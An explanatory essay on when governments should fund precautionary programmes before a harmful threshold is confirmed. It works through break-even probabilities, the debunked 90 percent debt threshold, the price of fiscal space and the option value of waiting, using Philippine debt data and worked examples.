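# Precautionary public spending under uncertainty: when to act before a threshold is known to be crossed

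## The decision and the probability at which spending pays

Precautionary public spending is money that a government commits before anyone can confirm the harm it targets. For example, a health ministry may buy vaccine when an outbreak is only a handful of cases, or a coastal state may raise its sea walls years before a flood. The money buys nothing if the harm never comes, but the bill is usually larger if the government holds back and the harm does come. The subject belongs mainly to public finance, though its simplest rule comes from weather forecasting, where road crews have long had to decide whether to salt a road that may not freeze.

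The hard cases involve a threshold, a level of some variable beyond which damage rises sharply or becomes hard to reverse. A lake, for example, can absorb fertiliser for years and then fill with algae in a season. Crossing the threshold is the breach, and it may happen well before anyone can confirm it, because effects take time to appear and be counted, and the first counts are later revised. A government that must decide in the meantime does not know whether the threshold has been crossed.

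Philippine debt figures show how wide the gap can be. In May 2026, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' debt-to-GDP ratio seen lingering above 60% amid energy crisis borrowings* (2026), the newest official figure for general-government debt, which leaves out what parts of the government owe one another, was 53.9 percent of GDP. It described the end of 2024. The Institute of International Finance, a body in Washington that tracks global debt, put the ratio at 59.6 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Anyone watching for a crossing of 60 percent had an official number almost a year and a half old, comfortably below the line, and an unofficial one nearly touching it. (Whether 60 percent deserves watching is a separate matter, and the answer below is mostly no.)

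Precautionary investment is spending made before a breach is confirmed. It can go to prevention, such as a levee, which lowers the chance of a breach, or to preparation, such as an evacuation plan, which lowers the loss if a breach occurs or has already occurred. The distinction matters most when the breach may already have happened, because prevention is too late after a breach, even one that no one has noticed, while preparation can still be worth its cost.

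Precautionary spending usually draws on fiscal space, the room a government has to borrow or spend more without endangering its ability to service its debt. The International Monetary Fund (IMF 2018) defines it slightly more narrowly, counting only room for discretionary measures that go beyond existing plans and put neither market access nor debt sustainability at risk. The debt ratio alone does not measure this room. Haksar, Moreno-Badia and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Preparedness*, explain that IMF staff also look at the composition of the debt, coming financing needs, assets the government could draw on and the strength of its fiscal institutions, and that their assessment can change quickly when market conditions change.

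A government can also be cautious through precautionary saving, which means holding back borrowing capacity for whatever goes wrong later. Haksar and colleagues liken fiscal space to "money in the bank", and a Fund press release from the same month, IMF (2018), adds that a country with space may consistently leave it unused or build up more. Saved capacity can pay for the response to an earthquake or a banking crisis, whereas investment commits the money to one harm but can reduce that harm before it grows. Prudence can therefore justify either, and Haksar and colleagues leave the use of fiscal space to a separate cost-benefit analysis. The Fund has given the Philippines both kinds of advice. In 2018 it recommended that the country use some of its space to support longer-term growth. Manila Bulletin's *IMF flags vanishing fiscal space as Philippine debt levels climb* (2026) reports that in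 April 2026 the Fund's Asia-Pacific director, Krishna Srinivasan, saw "not much by way of fiscal buffers" and urged the government to target its support narrowly.

### Real and conventional thresholds

Before estimating the probability of crossing a threshold, a government needs some assurance that the threshold is real. A small increase in the variable does slight harm below a real threshold and great harm above it. Other thresholds are lines that a treaty or a statistician has drawn on a smooth relationship between the variable and the harm.

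Checking a proposed threshold begins with the raw observations, before anyone has sorted them into bands. A plot of damage against the variable shows whether the curve jumps or bends near the proposed line. Analysts can then move the line, split the bands, change the weights or drop a country to see whether the break stays in the same place. They should also be able to name a mechanism that explains why the break occurs there and not elsewhere. It helps to know who chose the number and for what purpose.

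The best-known threshold to fail this check is public debt of 90 percent of GDP. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) sorted about 1,180 yearly observations from 20 advanced economies, from 1946 to 2009, into four bands by the ratio of public debt to GDP. Above 90 percent, median growth was about one percentage point lower than in the other bands, and mean growth was almost four points lower. Below 90 percent, they saw no obvious link between debt and growth. Supporters of austerity in Washington, London and Brussels soon cited the 90 percent figure.

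Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, obtained the working spreadsheet and recalculated the averages.

| Public debt, percent of GDP | Mean growth as published (percent a year) | Mean growth as corrected (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 30 to 60 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 60 to 90 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Above 90 | −0.1 | 2.2 |

Three faults and a small copying error together lowered the top debt band's average growth from 2.2 percent to −0.1 percent. A spreadsheet formula stopped five rows short and dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The sample also omitted early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had debt above 90 percent and grew well on average. Reinhart and Rogoff also weighted each country equally within a band, however many years it had spent there, so New Zealand's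 single remaining year, 1951, with growth of −7.6 percent, counted as much as Britain's 19 years, which averaged 2.4 percent. Any one of these three faults would have lowered the average only to 1.9 percent.

Average growth is still a percentage point lower when debt exceeds 90 percent of GDP than in the band below, so the correction does not show that debt is harmless. It does remove the sharp drop at 90 percent. When Herndon and colleagues split the top band, growth averaged 2.4 percent for debt between 90 and 120 percent of GDP and 1.6 percent above that, a gradual decline. A curve fitted to all the observations did not bend near 90 percent, and the data were compatible with average growth of 3 percent at any debt level between 38 and 117 percent. The only visible bend was below 30 percent, far from the levels under debate, and it faded in the later decades. These averages also do not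 show whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt, since a recession cuts tax revenue and pushes debt up.

Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the spreadsheet error and, according to Herndon and colleagues, also accepted that growth does not fall sharply at any clear debt level. They stood by their medians, which outliers affect less than means. Their corrected medians, which still count each country once, are 2.9 percent for the 60 to 90 band and 2.5 percent above it. The weighting is easier to defend than the broken formula because successive years in one country resemble each other, so 19 British years carry less information than 19 unrelated ones, as the critics grant. But a real threshold should appear under both weightings, and this one does not.

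Data availability partly explains the choice of 90 percent of GDP as the cut-off. In a follow-up note, *Debt and Growth Revisited*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) point out that about 92 percent of post-war observations lie below that level, and that a much higher cut-off would leave very few cases above it. This is a sensible reason to end a statistical band at 90 percent, but it does not imply that an economy would behave differently at 91.

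The 60 percent line has been an administrative boundary from the start. The European Community's *Protocol on the excessive deficit procedure*, which came out of the Maastricht treaty on monetary union, lists 60 percent of GDP for debt and 3 percent for the deficit as "reference values". VoxEU's *Maastricht values* sets out how the two are related: the yearly change in the debt ratio equals the deficit minus the product of nominal GDP growth and the debt ratio. With nominal growth of 5 percent, a deficit of 3 percent holds debt steady at 60 percent, because 0.05 × 60 = 3. But a deficit of 5 percent would hold it steady at 100 percent, so the arithmetic alone does not determine the choice of 60.

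History better explains the 60 percent debt limit. Social Europe's *Mickey Mouse Numbers in Economic History* reports the economist Luigi Pasinetti's view that 60 percent was the approximate average among member states during the negotiations. Belgium, Ireland and Italy were near or above 100 percent at the time, and the treaty allowed a higher ratio if it was falling fast enough. Buiter, in *Should We Worry About the Fiscal Numerology of Maastricht?*, calls both the 60 percent debt limit and the 3 percent deficit limit arbitrary, and Priewe (2020), in *Why 60 and 3 Percent?*, concludes that they entered the treaty more or less by coincidence. Staying below 60 percent does not guarantee safety either. Reinhart and Rogoff found that over half of emerging markets' defaults on external debt since 1970 happened at debt levels that would have met the limit.

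A government can also move a conventional threshold by announcing a new one. The Philippine government originally aimed to cut national-government debt to below 60 percent of GDP by 2025. In July 2025, as Hufana reported, the presidential palace was calling 70 percent the international threshold. The Development Budget Coordination Committee's *Medium-Term Fiscal Framework 2022-2030 Midterm Update* (2025) also uses 70 percent, and a footnote explains that the benchmark was 60 percent before Covid-19. The footnote specifies general-government debt, but the committee compares the benchmark with a national-government figure of 60.7 percent. *Debt-to-GDP ratio hits 22-year high* (Ta-Asan, 2026) reports that national-government debt had reached 66.9 percent of GDP by the end of September 2026, which is between the old and new benchmarks.

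Crossing a conventional threshold can still cause losses, because it may start a legal procedure or alarm lenders who watch the number. A government should count those losses if they are likely, but it should not treat the threshold as the point where the economy itself breaks down. Where damage rises smoothly, there is no breaking point to assign a probability to, and the government should instead ask how much harm each further unit of spending would avoid.

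### A worked example

Suppose that the threshold is real and that a government can buy a preparation programme for 1 percent of one year's GDP. A breach would cost 5 percent of GDP if the government were unprepared. Buying the programme now would avoid 4 percentage points of that loss, while buying it a year later would avoid only 2.5. If there is no breach, the programme brings no benefit. These are invented, round numbers.

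| | No breach | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 1 | 2 (the programme, plus the 1 of loss it cannot avoid) |
| Never spend | 0 | 5 |

Write p for the probability of a breach. Without the programme, the expected loss is 5p. With it, the government pays 1 for certain and bears the remaining loss of 1 with probability p, so the expected total is 1 + p. Spending is better when 1 + p is less than 5p, which means when 4p is greater than 1, or p is greater than 0.25. In general terms:

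break-even probability = cost of the programme ÷ loss the programme avoids

At a probability of 0.1, the expected cost is 1.1 with spending and 0.5 without it, so the government should not spend. At a probability of 0.4, the expected cost is 1.4 with spending and 2.0 without it, so the government should spend.

The break-even probability is the programme's cost divided by the loss it would avoid, though people often divide by the total loss from a breach instead. A programme that costs 1 and avoids a loss of 4 breaks even at a probability of 0.25, even if the total loss is 50. If it avoided only 2, the break-even probability would be 0.5, however terrible the harm. A frightening total is therefore a reason to look for better programmes, but it does not justify funding a weak one.

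Prevention needs a different calculation because it changes p, the probability of a breach. When a breach would cause a loss of 5, a prevention programme that costs 1 pays if it cuts p by more than 1/5, or 0.2. If p is only 0.15 at the start, no programme at that price can pay, even one that works perfectly. A programme that can cut p only from 0.9 to 0.8 does not pay either, although preparation at the same price clearly would.

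Meteorologists call the basic calculation the cost-loss model. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, sorts the outcomes of a warning into hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. Someone with no skilled forecast minimises expected loss by always protecting if the event's probability exceeds the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss, and never protecting if it is lower. This ratio is typically one tenth for users of weather warnings. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply the same rule to the European weather centre's forecasts, advising users whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss to act once the probability passes 0.1. Both papers assume that protection removes the whole loss, whereas the programme in the example removes four fifths of it.

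A low break-even probability means accepting many false alarms. Someone who acts whenever the probability is 0.12 will find the precaution unnecessary 88 times in 100 and will still be better off over the years. A government with a break-even probability of 0.25 should likewise expect many of its well-judged programmes to look wasteful afterwards.

### What "wait until it is known" demands

Ministers under pressure to spend often say they will act once the breach is certain, which sets the required probability close to one. Under the formula, a government that insists on 95 percent is treating a programme that costs 1 as if it avoided a loss of only 1.05. If the programme avoided a loss of 4, it would have to cost 3.8 to justify that requirement.

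Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same break-even probability. A false alarm, spending when there is no breach, wastes 1 percent of a year's GDP. A missed breach forgoes 4 percent in avoided loss but saves the 1 percent the programme costs, so its net cost is 3 percent. Spending breaks even when the odds of a breach equal the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed breach. Here those odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. Waiting for a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, would be right only if a false alarm cost 19 times as much as a missed breach. A false alarm would then have to cost 57 percent of a year's GDP, but the programme costs 1 percent. At a probability of 0.6, a government that never spends has an expected loss of 3.0 percent of GDP, against 1.6 percent with the programme.

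Some precautions are justified only when the threat is nearly certain. Closing every bank in the country on a suspicion of insolvency could cause the collapse it was meant to contain, and the harm from a false alarm would far exceed the money spent on the closure. A programme that costs almost as much as it saves is also hard to justify at moderate odds. But anyone who asks for proof before acting should be able to show that the precaution risks that kind of harm or costs nearly as much as it would save.

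By contrast, official thresholds for sovereign debt flag many cases in which default is unlikely. Brookings' *Expanding fiscal space for priority investments* (2025) describes the thresholds that the IMF and the World Bank chose for predicting default in the following year. In a sample of 1,356 country-years, debt exceeded the thresholds 523 times, and default followed in only 40 of those cases, or 8 percent. The thresholds missed 19 defaults among the other 833. The precaution here is fiscal restraint, a form of precautionary saving. If governments applied the same restraint in every flagged case, it would pay on average only if the loss avoided per default was more than 13 times the cost of restraint per case (523 ÷ 40).

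Officials presume that debt distress is costly enough to justify this. Brookings gives reason to doubt that, since only about one seventh of debt treatments after a default reduce the present value of what the country owes, and most merely reschedule payments. Needless restraint also delays spending on urgent needs. Acting on 8 percent is rational if the ratio of 13 holds, so the debate should be about that ratio.

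### What the rule leaves out

The break-even probability of 0.25 holds if each borrowed unit costs society exactly one unit. But borrowing also uses up fiscal space that the government may need in another emergency, and brings it nearer to a second threshold, the debt limit beyond which it can no longer borrow on normal terms. If a unit of fiscal space is worth more than one unit, the break-even probability rises in proportion.

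The comparison so far is also between spending now and never spending. A government can instead wait a year and decide with better information, though a programme started then would avoid less of the loss. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, by Jewson, Scher and Messori, extends the cost-loss model to this choice.

The rule compares average losses, so it treats a one-in-five chance of losing 5 as equal to a certain loss of 1. That suits a road authority that makes the same decision hundreds of times, but a government facing a single large breach may care more about the worst outcome than about the average. In Stephenson's numerical example, the warning policy with the lowest expected loss raises false alarms on 8 percent of days without an event, compared with 23 percent for the policy that best limits extreme losses. A government concerned about very large losses therefore has reason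 to act at a probability below 0.25.

The rule takes the probability p as given, but someone has to estimate it, often from outdated figures. For example, the Philippine debt ratio available in May 2026 was for a date seventeen months earlier.

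## What the fiscal space used up is worth

The price of fiscal space is what one unit of public borrowing costs society, counting the future uses it rules out, such as responding to a banking crisis or a war. The break-even probability of 0.25 is based on a price of 1, and it rises to 0.35 at a price of 1.4. To choose a price, a government needs a rough idea of how much fiscal space it has left and how much harm it would suffer from lacking that space later.

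### An uncertain debt limit

Economists often measure fiscal space as the distance between current debt and the debt limit. Ostry, Ghosh and colleagues (2010), in *Fiscal Space*, proposed inferring the limit from a government's record of adjusting its budget when debt rose. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Fiscal Fatigue, Fiscal Space and Debt Sustainability in Advanced Economies*, applied the idea to 23 countries with data from 1970 to 2007. Their method starts from the arithmetic of debt:

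change in the debt ratio = (r − g) × debt ratio − primary balance

Here r is the real interest rate on the debt, g is the real growth rate of the economy, and the primary balance is revenue minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP. If r exceeds g by 2 percentage points, a government with debt of 100 percent of GDP needs a primary surplus of 2 percent of GDP to keep its debt-to-GDP ratio steady. With debt of 150 percent, it needs a surplus of 3 percent.

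Governments do usually tighten their budgets as debt rises. Ghosh and colleagues found, however, that the response starts to weaken once debt reaches 90 to 100 percent of GDP and turns negative near 150 percent, a pattern they call fiscal fatigue. The debt limit lies roughly where the surplus that a government would run, judging by its record, stops covering the growth-adjusted interest bill. Past it, debt grows without bound and no interest rate is high enough to compensate lenders. (The weakening at 90 to 100 percent is a gradual change in how governments behave, so it does not revive the discredited claim that growth collapses at 90.)

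Ghosh and colleagues put the limit for the United States at 160.5, 173.1 or 183.3 percent of GDP, depending on the interest rate they assumed. Forecasters at the time expected American debt of about 110 percent of GDP in 2015, so the lowest estimate left 51 points of space. Ghosh and colleagues also simulated the effect of statistical error in the estimated budget response. Under the interest-rate assumption that gave 51 points, the United States had a 28 percent chance of having no space, a 52 percent chance of having more than 50 points, and a 1 percent chance of having more than 100.

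The error is so large because the limit is calculated by dividing a small surplus by a small r − g. When r − g is 1 percentage point, a country that can run a surplus 1 percent of GDP larger than estimated has a debt limit that is higher by 100 percent of GDP. The debt limit is therefore an unknown threshold too.

Such an estimate can be far off, as it was for Japan. Ghosh and colleagues found no level at which Japanese debt would settle, and estimated that there was almost no chance the country had any fiscal space left. Yet Japan has kept borrowing. The IMF put its debt at 206.5 percent of GDP in 2025 and expects the ratio to fall until at least 2031. A debt limit based on a government's past behaviour leaves out any fiscal effort it has not yet had to make.

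Bi (2011), in *Sovereign Default Risk Premia, Fiscal Limits and Fiscal Policy*, starts instead from the most tax revenue a government could raise. Higher tax rates discourage work, so revenue peaks at some rate and then falls. The largest surplus in any year is this peak revenue minus government purchases and transfers, scaled down by a factor between 0 and 1 for political unwillingness to tax that hard. The most debt the government could service is the sum of these surpluses over all future years, with later ones discounted. Because productivity and spending vary unpredictably, this limit is a probability distribution.

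The distribution differs by country. Heavy transfer payments lower it, and exposure to large shocks widens it. Bi offers this as an explanation of why New Zealand lost its top credit rating as its debt climbed from 58 to 75 percent of GDP, while Canada kept the same rating until its debt reached 90 percent.

In both models, interest rates stay low over a wide range of debt and then rise steeply near the limit. Bi finds that long-term rates move before short-term ones, which gives some warning. Even so, a low borrowing rate today is weak evidence that a government is far from its limit.

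The IMF assesses fiscal space with its Fiscal Space Framework, a spreadsheet introduced in 2016. Staff use it to combine a country's debt and financing figures with a debt-sustainability analysis and simulations of alternative budgets. The framework does not produce a numerical estimate, and for 69 countries the Fund publishes only a rating from "no space" to "substantial space".

Cohen-Setton, Montiel and Zoli reviewed these methods for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office in *IMF Tools and Analysis Underpinning Fiscal Policy Advice, 2008–23* (December 2025). They report that assessments of advanced economies became more convincing after the framework arrived, but they also describe errors in both directions. Country teams rarely count a government's cash and other liquid assets, which can make space look smaller than it is. Country officials tend to rely on reassuring results about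 long-run solvency and pay less attention to whether they can refinance debt about to mature, which makes space look larger. The Fund does not release the detailed table behind each verdict, so outsiders cannot easily check it, and a finance ministry cannot work out the value of fiscal space from a one-line verdict. Some critics see a built-in bias towards caution, and others want fiscal-space assessments to allow for risks that grow faster as a threshold approaches.

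### The case for holding space back

Financial crises provide the best evidence that unused space has value. In *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises*, Romer and Romer (2019) studied 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1980 to 2017. They used the OECD's half-yearly economic reports to grade each country's financial distress from 0 to 15, where 7 or more roughly matches what other researchers call a systemic crisis. They then estimated the path of GDP over the following five years and let it vary with the country's debt ratio at the end of the previous year.

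After distress of 7, GDP typically fell by about 7 percent in a country whose debt had been near 95 percent of GDP, and by less than 1 percent where debt had been near 25 percent. The low-debt country loosened its budget by 2 to 3 percent of GDP, excluding the slump's effect on revenue, while the high-debt country tightened its budget by more than 3 percent. *Why Some Times Are Different*, an earlier study by the same pair, also considered whether the central bank had room to cut interest rates. Output fell by less than 1 percent in countries with both fiscal space and room to cut rates, and by almost 10 percent in countries with neither.

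Romer and Romer regard their estimate of the damage after a crisis as an upper bound, because a falling economy also causes financial distress. Low-debt countries may also have other advantages, such as better-run budgets. But the difference in fiscal response is a plausible mechanism, since much research finds that tax cuts and public spending raise output.

High-debt governments did not always tighten their budgets because of lenders. When Romer and Romer added interest rates, credit ratings, the cost of insuring against default and bailout programmes to the analysis, the link between debt and austerity weakened only slightly. They also read four years of country reports on each of the 22 most severe crises and found that policymakers' ideas mattered more than access to credit in about half the cases of austerity. Spain and Italy tightened after 2008 because of trouble with lenders, but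 Britain and Austria chose to. South Korea tightened after 1997 even though it had plenty of fiscal space, and the United States spent heavily after 2007 despite somewhat high debt.

Part of the loss from using up fiscal space is therefore self-imposed. Ministers or treaty rules might force cuts at a given debt ratio even when lenders were still willing to lend. In that case, borrowing today reduces what the government will do in a crisis, but changing the rule might do less harm than giving up a good programme. A government that would choose austerity even with low debt gains little from saving fiscal space.

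Governments need a fiscal buffer fairly often. Cohen-Setton and colleagues cite an IMF estimate that adverse fiscal shocks have hit governments roughly once every 12 years and averaged about 6 percent of GDP.

Recent warnings about public debt support the same conclusion. According to Reuters' *IMF sounds alarm about high global public debt* (2025), the IMF urged countries in October 2025 to build up buffers and described an "adverse, but plausible" scenario in which global debt reaches 123 percent of GDP by the end of the decade. In April 2026, the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* reported that investors had repriced government debt in Japan, the United States and parts of Europe, and that higher debt and delayed budget repair now raised borrowing costs faster. Governments' interest payments worldwide had risen from 2 percent of GDP to nearly 3 percent in four years. The IMF again called on governments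 to rebuild buffers once conditions settled.

These market movements are weaker evidence of an approaching debt limit than they may seem. Britain's ten-year borrowing rate rose from 4.23 percent to 4.83 percent between 27 February and 1 April 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, but the IMF attributes the rise in borrowing rates across advanced economies to higher inflation expectations and a changed outlook for monetary policy. None of the recent episodes was as severe as Britain's in 2022. But higher rates make borrowing more expensive whatever their cause, which is itself a reason to value fiscal space more highly.

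### Space that is cheap or renews itself

The best-known argument that fiscal space costs little to use is the one economist Olivier Blanchard made in 2019, when interest rates on government debt in many advanced economies had been below growth rates for years. If r is lower than g, the first term in the debt equation is negative, and old debt shrinks relative to the economy without any tax increase. Suppose a government borrows 1 percent of GDP once and then borrows to pay all the interest on it. With r at 1 percent and g at 3 percent, that debt falls to about 0.55 percent of GDP after 30 years. If the rates are swapped, it grows to 1.8 percent.

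Low interest rates also raise the debt limit. Ghosh and colleagues' highest estimate of the limit for the United States, 183.3 percent of GDP, assumed that the interest rate exceeded the growth rate by 0.3 points. Their lowest, 160.5 percent, assumed a gap of 1.6 points. Widening the gap by 1.3 points therefore reduces fiscal space by about 23 points of GDP, even if the government borrows nothing more.

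Interest rates can rise long before the debt has shrunk, which weakens Blanchard's argument. Money and Banking's *Fiscal Space Has Limits Too*, written during the pandemic borrowing of 2020, judged the cost of further expansion minimal "at least for now". By 2023, inflation had pushed rates up. In April 2026, the IMF still found r below g for the world as a whole, but the margin was narrow, and governments' primary deficits more than offset its effect on debt. The IMF expects global debt to reach 100 percent of GDP in 2029. Blanchard's argument still has some force, but a government should not assume that debt taken on today will shrink by itself.

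Even an interest rate r well below the growth rate g only removes the premium on borrowing and brings the price of fiscal space down towards 1, because the programme still takes workers and materials away from other uses. The price falls below 1 only if those resources would otherwise have been idle or the spending brings in revenue later.

DeLong and Summers (2012), in *Fiscal Policy in a Depressed Economy*, consider a deep slump in which the central bank has already cut its interest rate to zero. People who stay out of work lose skills and contacts, and firms put off investment, so the slump leaves the economy permanently smaller, an effect economists call hysteresis. Temporary public spending that shortens the slump prevents some of this damage, and the tax revenue it preserves may cover the cost of the added debt.

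In their example, the government spends an extra $1 and GDP rises by $1.50 that year. A third of the increase returns to the budget as revenue, so debt rises by only $0.50. At a real interest rate of 1 percent, the interest on this debt is half a cent a year. If each dollar of output lost in a slump lowers GDP by one cent in every later year, the spending also raises future GDP by 1.5 cents a year. A third of that, half a cent, returns to the budget each year, which is enough to pay the interest indefinitely.

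With growth included, the spending pays for itself if

r ≤ g + ημτ ÷ (1 − μτ)

The multiplier μ is the rise in output this year per unit of spending. The tax share τ is the part of each extra unit of GDP that reaches the budget, through higher taxes and lower benefits. The hysteresis coefficient η is the permanent loss of yearly output per unit of output lost in the slump. One unit of spending adds 1 − μτ to the debt, and holding the debt ratio steady costs (r − g)(1 − μτ) a year. The spending also raises future revenue by ημτ a year. The condition is that the cost be no higher than this gain, or (r − g)(1 − μτ) ≤ ημτ.

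DeLong and Summers set g at 2.5 percent and τ at one third, and calculated the highest real interest rate at which the spending would pay for itself.

| Hysteresis η | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1.0 | Multiplier 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.025 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 0.10 | 4.5% | 7.4% | 12.3% |

In June 2012, the American government could borrow for ten years at a real rate of −0.59 percent, far below every figure in the table. Equitable Growth's *Implications of Reifschneider, Wascher, and Wilcox's Estimates* derives an η of 0.15 from a later estimate of that slump's damage, which would make the case even stronger.

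The result depends heavily on the slump. In normal times, a central bank can raise interest rates to cancel the effect of public spending on demand, so μ is close to zero. The second term then vanishes and the condition reduces to r ≤ g, Blanchard's case. The condition fails if the slump does no lasting damage and r exceeds g, or if lenders demand a large premium. The model also does not cover a politically popular programme that never ends, because DeLong and Summers assume that the government can reverse the spending.

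Other economists questioned the inputs. In a published discussion of the paper, Ramey asked whether slumps leave such damage and whether the multiplier is larger when interest rates are at zero, and cautioned against extrapolating from past interest rates. In a comment with the same main title, *Fiscal Policy in a Depressed Economy*, Rowthorn noted that the benefits in the model grow forever, and worked out cases in which they stay constant or fade. If the yearly gain stays constant, g drops out of the right-hand side, and with a multiplier of 1 and η of 0.05 the highest acceptable rate falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

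The rise in interest rates since 2022 weakens the argument in two ways. r is higher, and policy rates are no longer at zero, where central banks could not offset public spending. A government that wants to rely on self-financing today therefore needs a justification other than a general boost to demand. A flood barrier that keeps a port open may provide one, because tax revenue from the port does not depend on central bank policy.

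### From space to a price

In the running example, the programme costs 1 percent of GDP and avoids a loss of 4 if there is a breach. Including the price of fiscal space gives

break-even probability = price of fiscal space × cost of the programme ÷ loss the programme avoids

With a price of 1.4, this is 1.4 × 1 ÷ 4, or 0.35. At a breach probability of 0.4, the expected cost is 1.8 percent of GDP with the programme (1.4 for the programme and 0.4 for the loss it cannot avoid) and 2.0 percent without it. The government should still spend, but the advantage of doing so is smaller than before. At a probability of 0.3, it should spend if the price is 1 but not if it is 1.4.

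The figure of 1.4 is an assumption, but Romer and Romer's results allow a rough check. After a crisis, GDP falls about 6 points further in their high-debt case than in their low-debt case. The two cases differ by 70 points of debt, so each extra point of debt goes with a fall about 0.09 points deeper. If that gap lasted the full five years, the lost output would total about 0.45 percent of one year's GDP. Their sample has a severe crisis about once every 50 years per country, so the expected loss is about 0.009 percent of GDP a year. For debt that stays in place for 20 years, the total is nearly 0.2 percent, which gives a price of about 1.2. Including pandemics, wars and natural disasters would raise the price. However, the calculation also treats the whole correlation with debt as cause and effect, which probably overstates the price. A price of 1.4 is therefore somewhat cautious for a government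 with moderate debt, but not excessive.

The price should be higher closer to the debt limit, because each further unit of borrowing is more likely to be the one that crosses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government's limit follows a normal distribution with a mean of 150 percent of GDP and a standard deviation of 15, and that crossing it would cost 25 percent of GDP. If we count only this danger, the price and the programme's break-even probability would be as follows.

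| Current debt (percent of GDP) | Added chance of crossing the limit from one more point of debt | Price of fiscal space | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 percentage points | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 120 | 0.4 percentage points | 1.1 | 0.27 |
| 135 | 1.7 percentage points | 1.4 | 0.35 |

High debt also makes borrowing more expensive well before a government reaches the limit. IMF staff use a rule of thumb, described by Cohen-Setton and colleagues, that the interest rate rises by about 0.04 percentage points for each extra percent of GDP in projected debt. A government that owes 100 percent of GDP would eventually pay that increase on its whole debt as it refinanced, which would add 0.04 percent of GDP a year to its interest bill. That equals the interest on the new borrowing itself at a rate of 4 percent. If the government owed 25 percent of GDP, the increase would add only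 0.01 percent. Interest paid to a country's own citizens is partly a transfer and not a loss to society, but the government still has to find the revenue. The rule is also less dependable than it looks, because the surge in rates that economists expected after the debt build-up of 2008 and 2009 mostly did not happen.

The break-even probability is lower for a programme that protects the budget. The figure of 0.35 assumes that the avoided loss of 4 would fall on households and firms. Often the government would bear some of it, through lost taxes or emergency aid, and would have to borrow to cover it. Avoiding that borrowing saves fiscal space, which is worth 1.4 per unit, the same as the space the programme uses. If 1 of the 4 would otherwise have become public debt, the benefit in a breach is 3 + 1.4 = 4.4, and the break-even probability is 1.4 ÷ 4.4, or about 0.32. If all 4 would have become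 public debt, the benefit is 5.6 and the break-even probability returns to 0.25. Scarce borrowing room is therefore a weak argument against a programme that mainly prevents larger government borrowing later, but it is still a good argument against one whose benefits do not reach the budget.

Ministers who cannot agree on a price for fiscal space can calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. This switching price is the probability of a breach multiplied by the loss avoided, divided by the programme's cost. If the probability is 0.6, the switching price is 2.4, which a government with moderate debt would struggle to justify. If the probability is 0.3, the switching price is 1.2. That is close to the rough estimate from financial crises, so the choice depends on how near the government is to its debt limit.

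## What waiting gains and what delay costs

The break-even probability of 0.25 leaves out the choice to wait for better information. A government that waits gains the option value of waiting, which comes from keeping a costly, irreversible choice open until it knows more. It also bears the cost of delay, which is the part of the loss that only spending now would avoid.

The argument for waiting began in the economics of conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development, such as building on wild land whose future value is uncertain. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that they assumed information about the consequences would arrive with time whatever society decided. A society that waits can still build once it knows more, but it cannot restore the land after building, so the prospect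 of information strengthens the case for waiting. Claude Henry, also in 1974, reached a similar result, which he called the irreversibility effect. Neither argument depends on risk aversion.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in two periods. Someone who will learn the facts before the second period can pick the best action in each case that may arise. Someone who will learn nothing has to pick the one action that does best on average. Choosing case by case can never do worse, and the amount by which it does better is the quasi-option value:

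quasi-option value = average result of the best action in each case − result of the action that is best on average

The OECD defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Building on wild land does irreversible damage, so waiting protects nature. Precautionary spending is often irreversible too, because a government cannot sell back a finished flood barrier, so the same reasoning supports delaying the spending.

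### A year's wait in the worked example

This example returns the price of fiscal space to 1 and assumes that after a year the government will know for certain whether there has been a breach. Real evidence is late and imperfect, so waiting for it is worth less. The programme costs 1 percent of GDP whether it starts now or in a year, and the cost of delay is 4 − 2.5, or 1.5. The table gives the net benefit of each plan compared with never spending.

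| | No breach | Breach | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | −1 | 3 | 4p − 1 |
| Wait a year, then spend only if there is a breach | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5p |

Spending now is better than waiting when 4p − 1 is greater than 1.5p, that is, when p is greater than 0.40. At a probability of 0.30, which is above the break-even probability of 0.25, spending now has an expected net benefit of 0.20 percent of GDP. But waiting is worth 0.45 percent, so the government should wait. At a probability of 0.60, spending now is worth 1.4 percent and waiting only 0.9 percent.

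The general rule comes from comparing the two plans case by case. Write C for the programme's cost and D for the cost of delay. If there is no breach, the government that waited is better off by C. If there is one, it is worse off by D. Spending now is therefore better when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives

break-even probability = C ÷ (C + D)

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived the same rule for business investment. A firm should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment is a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. At a breach probability of 0.30, the expected cost of delay is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is less than the expected loss from a mistaken commitment, 0.7 × 1 = 0.70.

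The rule holds as long as the late programme would still be worth buying after a breach. If it would avoid less damage than it costs, a government that waits will never spend, and the break-even probability returns to 0.25. The next table keeps the early programme fixed and changes only how effective the late one is.

| Loss avoided by spending a year later | Cost of delay | Break-even probability |
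|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
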